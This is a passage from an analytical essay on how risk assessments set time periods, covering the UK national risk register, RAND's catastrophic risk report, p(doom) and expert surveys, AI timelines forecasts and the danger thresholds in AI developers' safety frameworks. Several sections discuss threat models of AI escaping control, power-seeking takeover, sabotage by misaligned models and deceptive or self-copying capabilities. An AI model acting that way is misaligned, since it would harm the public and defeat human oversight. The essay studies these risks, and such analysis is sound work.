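The division between acute and chronic risks can also leave out dangers that build slowly and then strike suddenly. In October 2025, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered a question about climate tipping points, the levels of warming beyond which parts of the climate may change abruptly or irreversibly. His reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* (2025), described the register as covering acute risks "likely to occur over the next two-five years". But the register describes all its risks as relatively unlikely,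 and some have less than a 0.2% chance. The minister's description, taken literally, would exclude many of the worst catastrophes.

### Where AI appears

AI first appeared in the 2023 register, which described its implications as "spanning chronic and acute" risks, according to Tech Monitor. AI had no entry of its own in that edition. The 2025 edition discussed it under chronic risks. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* has a chapter on AI, which covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks, job losses and a possible arms race between countries. The chapter also warns that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but does not discuss people losing control of an AI system.

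In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include such a loss of control. Jarvis replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had a separate AI risk register that included loss of control (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The risks that the government added in July did not include loss of control over AI, and the new guide again lists AI as a chronic risk.

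AI can still affect the scores of other entries. Departments must show how chronic risks make acute ones worse, and the guide notes that AI makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. The Cabinet Office also discusses AI as a longer-term challenge in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), where it emphasises jobs, deepfakes and public trust.

Jarvis's answer explained where the government keeps its assessment of loss of control but gave no reason for treating that risk as chronic. Job losses from AI fit the government's definition of a chronic risk, but an AI system that suddenly escaped its operators' control and disabled a power network would fit its definition of an acute risk, which is a distinct event needing an emergency response. Because the public register has no entry for loss of control, readers cannot use it to compare that risk with a pandemic. *AI's national‑security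 risks are falling through the gaps*, published in The Strategist, quotes an estimate of a 10–20% chance of losing control of an AI system over five years, which would fall in the same likelihood band as a pandemic.

Officials may reasonably distrust that estimate. But the register already shows uncertainty as lines around each risk's position on the chart, so officials could include an AI scenario with very long lines. They would first have to specify what the AI system does and how much damage follows, since "loss of control" could mean anything from a brief fault to the end of human government.

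### The House of Lords and the Covid-19 Inquiry

When a House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021, Britain's national risk assessment looked only two years ahead for all risks. The committee thought this was too short and led the government to neglect slow-building dangers. It also argued that the government relied too much on estimates of likelihood, which are weak for rare disasters, and paid too little attention to the country's vulnerability.

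By the 2023 edition, the government had lengthened the period to five years for non-malicious risks. The longer period changes the ranking of the risks only if some are growing faster than others and the forecasters allow for it. The change also meant that malicious and non-malicious risks were assessed over different periods.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, published its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, in July 2024. The Inquiry found that the government had relied too heavily on one scenario, an influenza pandemic, and had planned more for coping with illness and deaths than for stopping the disease from spreading. It also found that the government had given too little thought to long-term risks and to the people an emergency would hit hardest, such as those already in poor health. Pandemic influenza had been among the register's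 highest-ranked risks for years, so a short assessment period can't explain these failures.

The Inquiry recommended that the government assess a range of scenarios for each risk, consider prevention, examine how long-term and short-term risks affect each other, and assess each risk's effect on vulnerable people. It used "vulnerable" in the disaster researchers' sense, which differs from RAND's.

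In its January 2025 response, the UK government (2025) accepted that the country had not been as prepared as it should have been. The Cabinet Office has since made several changes:

- In November 2025 it gave departments new guidance on assessing how crises affect vulnerable people.
- It developed a tool that estimates how many people particular risks would affect disproportionately, and tested it in a national pandemic exercise.
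- It began reviewing the method behind the national assessment, including the use of several scenarios for each risk. It plans to apply the results from 2027.

The UK government still assesses acute and chronic risks separately. Its update on the Inquiry's recommendation (UK government, 2025) describes the classified assessment as its authoritative account of the most serious acute risks. Departments must now consider how chronic risks contribute to acute ones, which answers part of the Inquiry's criticism. But chronic risks still have no likelihood or impact scores that would let officials rank them against acute risks such as floods.

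Covid-19 is strong evidence that ranking a danger highly doesn't guarantee good preparation for it. A pandemic was already near the top of the ranking, so Covid-19 is weaker evidence that officials ranked the wrong dangers. Plans depended heavily on the next pandemic being influenza, and ranking pandemics highly could not make up for that.

### The thirty-year assessment in the United States

The US Congress chose a much longer period of 30 years. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, requires the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to report on the risk, within that period, of events that could seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. The report must estimate likelihood and consequences separately where such estimates are feasible and credible. It must also cover human extinction, and the agencies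 must produce a new report every ten years.

RAND carried out the assessment for the first report. Henry Willis, the lead author of RAND's 2005 monograph on terrorism, also led *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). It covers six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, and sudden, severe climate change. Willis and colleagues concluded that human activities had been raising the overall risk and that it would probably keep rising over the coming decade.

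RAND judged that AI could make other catastrophes, including nuclear war and pandemics, more likely or more severe, and could also destabilise governments and economies directly. It did not give a probability for an AI catastrophe. US law required a 30-year outlook, but AI, unlike asteroids and supervolcanoes, has no long record of past events from which to estimate a probability over that period. Without a probability, officials could say that the risk from AI was rising but not whether it was larger or smaller than the risk from a supervolcano.

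The American intelligence agencies assess threats over a much shorter period. The annual threat assessment that the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published in March covers serious threats to the country "primarily during the next year". A one-year period suits agencies that have to find and stop particular attackers, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to spend 20 years strengthening a power network.

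### What a short period hides

Short periods have advantages. Forecasters know more about the next five years than about the next 30, and other people can check their forecasts sooner. Departments can also agree on one specific scenario more easily when they don't have to guess what technology or the climate will be like in the 2050s.

But ranking dangers by their risk over a short period can place a growing danger too low. Suppose a steady danger has a 3% chance of happening in every five-year period, while a growing danger has a 0.5% chance in the first five years and its chance doubles in each later period. Each figure is the chance if the event has not happened before that period.

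| Years from now | Steady danger | Growing danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 5–10 | 3% | 1% |
| 10–15 | 3% | 2% |
| 15–20 | 3% | 4% |
| 20–25 | 3% | 8% |
| 25–30 | 3% | 16% |
| All 30 years | 17% | 28% |

The steady danger is six times as likely as the growing one over five years, but less likely over 30. If officials repeat the five-year assessment on schedule, they will rank the growing danger first after 15 years. That may be soon enough if they can fix the problem in a few months. If they only then start on a remedy that takes 15 years to build, the country will face a 26% chance of disaster before it is ready.

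The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) scores worst-case scenarios over five years in its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025). According to Clinical Services Journal's *UKHSA publishes first Health Security Risk Assessment in boost to pandemic preparedness*, the agency gives diseases spread by insects and ticks relatively low scores, but expects them to become a greater problem later as conditions in Britain favour their spread. A hospital manager can mostly rely on the five-year scores to plan next year's staffing, but officials deciding whether to develop a vaccine that will take ten years need an estimate for the years after it is ready.

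## Expert estimates of catastrophe from AI, with and without dates

Governments have mostly avoided giving a probability for a catastrophe caused by AI. Researchers, company executives and commentators give one more readily and call it "p(doom)", a term that spread widely after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Someone might say "my p(doom) is 20%" without stating a period or defining doom.

The essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* objects that p(doom) can mean many different things. It may be the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years. It may also be the chance that everyone dies soon after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match human abilities, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for the chance that AI ever kills everyone.

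The same beliefs can therefore produce several estimates. Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving within ten years and an 80% chance within a century, and that if it arrives, it has a 25% chance of killing everyone soon afterwards. The forecaster's p(doom) is then 7.5% over ten years, 20% over a century and 25% if superintelligence arrives. Two people who shared these beliefs could quote different figures and think they disagreed.

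Estimates can also differ because people define doom differently. A reader's comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagines two people who both expect AI to take power from humanity without killing everyone. One counts that as doom and says 90%, while the other counts only extinction and says 5%.

Speakers can avoid these problems by naming the outcome and the date, as in "a 20% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050." Even vague numbers can be informative if they are extreme. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball debated each other, Tegmark's p(doom) was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%. A gap that wide probably reflects a real disagreement, whatever each of them meant by doom. But most people's figures are closer together, and many are quoted without the definitions needed to compare them.

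A single figure also doesn't show what the speaker expects people to do. Someone may give a low number because they expect governments to stop any dangerous project, and a listener may then conclude that governments needn't act. Forecasters can prevent this by giving one probability of catastrophe if companies carry on as they are and another if they take precautions.

### Whether an unprecedented event has a probability

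A deeper objection is that even if everyone defined their terms, the evidence could not settle the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, so reasonable people could give very different estimates indefinitely.

The argument uses Bayes's rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. The rule multiplies the odds of one theory against another by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first theory than under the second. Suppose one astronomer starts with odds of 9 to 1 that an asteroid will hit the Earth, and another starts with 1 to 9. They then make a measurement that is a thousand times more likely if the asteroid will miss. Their odds become 9 to 1,000 and 1 to 9,000, so both now put the chance of an impact below 1%.

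Such measurements may not be available for AI. One theory might hold that advanced systems will behave well until they are strong enough to take over, and another that laws and institutions will keep them safe. Both theories predict a year without a takeover. If they predict it equally well, such a year doesn't change the odds between the theories, and two people who began at 9 to 1 and 1 to 9 stay there. Some events may even increase their disagreement. If an AI system finds thousands of software flaws, one person may see a dangerous ability and the other a useful tool for defenders.

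Defenders of p(doom) reply that a lack of precedent does not by itself prevent a sound estimate. Because they agree on the physics, astronomers could work out that an approaching object the size of the Moon would destroy their planet, even if nothing had ever hit it before. But people who disagree about AI often disagree about which mechanisms matter. One proposed remedy is for the two sides to choose an observable event in advance, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing power, and agree on how it would change their estimates.

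The objection is strongest for estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe once it is able to. It is weaker for estimates of when AI will become that capable, since researchers can measure progress and revise their forecasts. People still have to make decisions even if the objection is right. A government deciding whether to fund a safety programme can at least check whether it would make the same choice at a 1% chance of catastrophe as at a 20% chance.

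### Estimates for a century and for 2070

Some of the best-known estimates do state a period. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that does not share human values at one in ten over the next century. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gave about 5% by 2070. Carlsmith reached this figure by multiplying the chances of six steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

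- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically with advanced skills (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that do (40%).
- Some of the systems people deploy seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
- This grows until humanity has lost nearly all its power (40%).
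- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 5.1%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%. In a forecasting tournament that Noetel cites, participants put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%.

The table converts these figures to a common period, assuming a constant annual rate from the year of each estimate.

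| Estimate | As stated | Annual rate | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 10% over a century | 0.11% | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% by 2070 | 0.10% | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | over 10% by 2070 | over 0.22% | about 20% or more |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | about 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 4% |

At a constant annual rate, Ord's estimate is almost the same as Carlsmith's first one, although the stated probability is twice as high. A constant rate poorly describes what either of them believed, though. Carlsmith gave only a 65% chance that the necessary AI would be feasible by 2070, so little of the 5% could have fallen in the first few years. The tournament's figure is for a narrower outcome, since an existential catastrophe can leave survivors.

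In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked separate groups about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, with and without a time limit, so the answers can be compared to see whether a time limit changes them.

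| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| No time limit, caused by humans' inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The 100-year limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Perhaps the researchers thought that AI would either destroy humanity within a century or become safe by then. If so, about nine-tenths of the risk falls within the century.

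Alternatively, the researchers may have paid little attention to the period. Answers to the third version of the question support this explanation. That version covers only some of the ways AI could cause the catastrophe, so the probability should be no higher than in the first version, yet both the median and the mean were higher. Researchers whose answers rise when the question becomes narrower may not adjust them carefully for time either. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the period makes no difference. Asking different groups about 10, 30 and 100 years would be a better test.

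### A race between catastrophe and a solution

Carlsmith's multiplication has an end date but otherwise doesn't account for the order of events. It leaves out the possibility that people solve the problem, or that some other disaster strikes, before AI gets out of control. An entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy added these possibilities.

The revised model simulates which of three outcomes comes first: a catastrophe from AI that humans can't control, a catastrophe with another cause, or a complete solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The modeller took the probabilities and dates mainly from a small 2022 survey of people concerned about AI risk. Each of the thousands of simulations kept the probabilities at their averages, drew the dates at random from the survey answers, and recorded which outcome came first.

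The simulated chance of an out-of-control AI catastrophe was 9.8% if nothing else could happen first, and 6.7% if something else could. So something else came first in about a third of the simulated futures in which AI would otherwise have caused a catastrophe.

The survey's median dates were 2054 to 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for a solution to alignment. A model that used only those medians would always place the solution a few years after the catastrophe. Drawing dates at random gives some weight to the answers of the respondents, about a fifth of the total, who expected the solution to come first.

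The fall in the estimate is not surprising, because adding competing events to the model can only lower the chance that an AI catastrophe happens first. The size of the fall depends on a survey that the modeller admits had ambiguous questions. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that removes all the danger, but progress may well be partial. Humanity's overall risk falls by less than the full 3.1 percentage points, because some of that probability moves to other disasters, such as nuclear war.

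Even so, the model shows why dates matter to someone who cares only about whether a catastrophe ever happens. If people invent the dangerous AI in 2070 instead of 2024, they have longer to find a solution, and the risk in the model roughly halves.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

Noetel's study of 272 experts, which covers a five-year period, is the most detailed attempt so far to compare AI risks over the same dates. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026. The experts worked in 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

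The 24 risks ranged from biased decisions and loss of privacy to cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by September 2030, from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

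An expert who thought a risk had a 5% chance of negligible harm, 10% of minor, 30% of substantial, 35% of severe and 20% of catastrophic harm would give it a mean severity of 3.55 on a scale from 1 to 5. These answers resemble a coarse version of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, with a stated period. The mean combines probability with severity, so two sets of answers with the same mean can give different chances of catastrophic harm.

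The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies continue their present practices and add no new precautions specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals for the experts' average.

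| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

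"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapon design and self-copying, which could cause mass harm through misuse, an accident or an AI system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. The first two categories overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in either.

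The order of the top five risks means little because their severity scores are so close. The order also depends on the measure. AI systems that pursue the wrong goals had a higher chance of causing a catastrophe (about 17%) than false information did, but a lower mean severity. A government that mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes should therefore rank risks by their chance of catastrophe rather than their mean severity.

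Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, every risk still had at least a 5% chance, and five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The mitigations also changed the order of the risks, with competitive dynamics falling to 7%, below environmental harm at 12%.

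### Ratings of vulnerability

The experts separately rated vulnerability from 1 to 5, based on how much a group or industry depends on or is exposed to AI and how badly it would suffer if something went wrong. This meaning of vulnerability is closer to the disaster researchers' than to RAND's. Multiplying the rating by the chance of catastrophe would count some factors twice, because that chance already reflects how well people would cope.

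Users of AI and members of the public affected by it scored 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly scored 2. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable industries, and gave the main responsibility for reducing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. These ratings suggest whom to protect and who should act, but they don't measure how much a particular step would lower the chance of a catastrophe.

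All the experts also named the three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. People relying too heavily on AI came eighth on this list but 20th by severity. Asking experts for their main worries would therefore produce a somewhat different list from asking them for probabilities and harms.

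### How far to trust the five-year figures

The experts knew about AI risks but had no record of accurate forecasts. Of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part. Those who did may have been more worried than those who didn't. Each rated only risks in their own field. Noetel notes that subject experts often give higher probabilities of extreme events than the best general forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, although "catastrophe" in those tournaments typically meant a much larger event, such as 800 million deaths.

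The confidence intervals do not capture this problem. They show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

Another difficulty is that the study's definition of catastrophe covers harms of very different sizes. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the study's financial threshold of $100 billion. The study's lead research team recognised that the harms at each level might not be equivalent. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that most risk frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". That may be right for a million deaths, but Hurricane Katrina alone caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and people tolerate a substantial chance of another such storm.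 The study does not show which kind of harm the experts had in mind, so its percentages are not comparable with estimates of the probability of human extinction.

The experts also did not estimate the total chance of a catastrophe, and it can't be calculated from the 24 probabilities because the risks are connected and the same disaster might count under several headings. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If every catastrophe involved dangerous capabilities, the total would be only 21.5%.

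Experts estimated that successful mitigation would cut the five-year chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to about 12%. However, the study's description of the mitigations was deliberately vague, and different experts probably imagined different policies. Their estimates therefore show that they thought precautions would help, but not which precautions a government should choose or what they would cost.

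### When forecasts of faster progress move the danger closer

The Delphi experts finished their ratings in November 2025. A year later, new evidence led several prominent forecasters to expect powerful AI much sooner. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration.

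Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

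These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so estimating the risk of catastrophe also requires the chance that such AI would cause one. Suppose that chance is 20%, any catastrophe would come soon after the AI, and the AI is certain to arrive eventually. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had earlier given a 23% chance that AI would outperform top experts by the end of 2027. The table compares that figure with both ends of the new range.

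| Forecast | AI arrives by the end of 2027 | Catastrophe by the end of 2027 | Catastrophe ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 23% | 4.6% | 20% |
| New, low end | 35% | 7% | 20% |
| New, high end | 65% | 13% | 20% |

An undated p(doom) would be 20% in every row, even though the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2027 may have nearly tripled. Converting a 20% chance over a century to the same period at a constant rate would be even more misleading, because it gives only about 0.25%.

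The all-time figure may also change. In the model of a race between catastrophe and a solution, earlier AI leaves less time to solve alignment, which raises the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Lifland and colleagues share this concern, arguing that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher and calling for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

Forecasts of AI progress have moved both earlier and later, so one update is not a reliable guide. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They considered that the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. The group's forecasts moved later during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines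 Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts only slightly. The November forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and its forecasters warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move to earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz also warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027, and against plans that assume more time. A dated estimate should therefore cover several periods.

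A forecast has to define the event as well as give a date. Mowshowitz lists six things people may be forecasting when they discuss AI timelines, including AI taking over AI research, AI visibly taking control, and everyone being dead. Another is the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come well before anyone died, so a forecast of deaths by a certain date could lead people to overestimate how long they have to act.

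### Catastrophe without a single decisive event

All these forecasts are harder to interpret if the catastrophe has no clear starting date. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. This is how existential catastrophe is usually pictured, and Ord defines it as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

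Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has left people unable to agree on basic facts, and constant surveillance has damaged their trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and insecure household devices have given criminals new ways to attack important networks. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments struggling with crises at home fail to coordinate a global response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

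Forecasters would miss this catastrophe if they asked only about a takeover by superintelligence, and if they asked about each harm separately, they might judge none of them large enough to end civilisation. The Delphi study has a version of this second problem because it covered 24 risks separately, although some of them clearly make others worse.

Kasirzadeh's argument also complicates a long-running dispute between people who worry about extinction and people who worry about present harms such as discrimination. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest that both groups could use ordinary risk management. Their illustrative chart gives extinction from runaway AI a low likelihood and a very high impact, and bias an extremely high likelihood and a lower impact. The chart has no stated period, and it shows the two dangers as separate points.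 If Kasirzadeh is right, reducing some of today's social harms would also lower the chance of a later collapse.

One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered, so it does not show that the damage would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody can predict how so many small harms will interact. Kasirzadeh accepts that the problem is complex and proposes monitoring different parts of society for signs that they are approaching a breaking point. Nobody yet knows where those breaking points are, and the 2040 scenario has no stated probability.

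The accumulation of smaller harms makes forecasting harder, but a forecast still needs a stated period. In RAND's terms, many of these harms raise society's vulnerability. Suppose the chance of a major attack on power grids stays at 10% a year. If one such attack in 1,000 would lead to permanent collapse today, the risk is 0.01% a year. If the gradual damage raises that proportion to one in 20 by 2040, the risk becomes 0.5% a year, fifty times as high, and a forecaster who tracked only the threat would miss the increase.

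Forecasters could therefore estimate both the chance of an irreversible collapse by 2040 and how much worse society's ability to withstand a shock will be by then. People can partly measure that ability beforehand, for example by how long hospitals could run without grid power. Britain's separate analysis of chronic risks covers many of the same gradual harms, but it gives no probabilities, so it doesn't provide the first estimate. On the accumulative view, mitigation could succeed without preventing any attacks, if better backup systems and more trusted institutions meant that society recovered from each one.

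## Danger thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

The leading AI developers mainly use capability thresholds to decide whether to release a model. These are levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards. For example, a company might promise to guard a model more closely once the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A risk threshold would instead limit the estimated harm, or the chance of a stated harm, over a stated period.

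Under RAND's definition, a threat requires both intent and capability. A model that can help make a weapon supplies some of the capability, but a finding about the model doesn't show how many people want a weapon or how often they will try to get one.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in its current version, 3.4, since 8 July. It sets four thresholds:

- **Known chemical or biological weapons:** the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use one.
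- **New chemical or biological weapons:** a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon could do as much damage as Covid-19 or more.
- **Misaligned AI in important positions:** people rely heavily on a model that could plausibly carry out sabotage, irreversibly raising the chance of a later catastrophe.
- **Automated research:** models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI's contribution to research has doubled the pace of progress.

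The two weapons thresholds cover the model's ability, the kind of person who might misuse it and roughly how bad the result could be, but not how many such people there are or how often they try. Anthropic assesses its own defences separately, in Risk Reports published every three to six months. For each danger, it must analyse the residual risk, "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", and explain whether the benefits justify it.

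The policy doesn't say how much leftover risk is acceptable or over what period. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main claims about misaligned models in words rather than numbers. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". Readers can't compare such claims with an annual rate for pandemics or asteroids.

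Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy did not give a number either, but their commitments were firmer. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". Under the original policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

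In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to delaying its models when it has a clear lead in building very capable ones, or when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has not matched. It may also pause at other times.

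The argument has some merit, because withdrawing one model does little to stop an attacker who can get the same help from another. But if five companies offer equally helpful models, each can truthfully say that its own adds little risk, and nobody is responsible for the total risk. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk. Its board and an independent trust must also approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

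The automated-research threshold uses time to define a speed of progress, but it doesn't state a period over which anyone has assessed the chance of harm. Anthropic defines doubled progress as making as much progress in one year as it would otherwise expect in two. If AI systems normally improved ninefold in a year on some measure, doubled progress would mean improving 81-fold in a year.

Anthropic can cross this threshold based on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected, rather than anything it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but they make it less clear whether an outside review is required. The policy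 requires one for heavily redacted Risk Reports when they cover a model that crosses the threshold, whereas the filing concerned the company's overall progress.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security work could keep up.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

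The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with "High" capability could worsen existing routes to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI tracks capabilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

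OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs such safeguards even during development. The company considers residual risk by judging how likely severe harm is with safeguards in place. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But it doesn't put a number on "sufficiently" or state the period that the likelihood covers.

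In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz criticizes OpenAI for tracking a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. These tests exclude much of what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, in which many gradual and individually reversible harms weaken society.

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the higher level, Critical. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after a few days of tests on Astra, a model then in development, the company could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it does not give the probability that Astra had the ability or the probability that someone would use it to do damage. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had earlier noted that the framework did not yet specify the safeguards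 for Critical models.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research and misaligned systems. The company runs early-warning tests meant to detect an ability before a model fully has it. Before releasing a model that has reached a threshold, staff must make a case that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

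Google DeepMind's wording is the closest of the three to RAND's definition of risk. The company's first level for weapons applies when a model gives attackers with low or medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a quantity, so this level would be a risk threshold if the company stated how much harm it meant and over what period.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
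|---|---|---|---|
| Who might misuse the model to make weapons | People with basic training, or well-funded teams | Novices or experts | Attackers with low or medium resources |
| How many people will try | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Defences | Assessed in Risk Reports | Assessed before release, or during development for Critical models | Assessed before release |
| Impact | As bad as Covid-19 or worse, for new weapons | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Severe scale" |
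| Period for the tolerated risk | None | None | None |

### Starting from a tolerated level of harm

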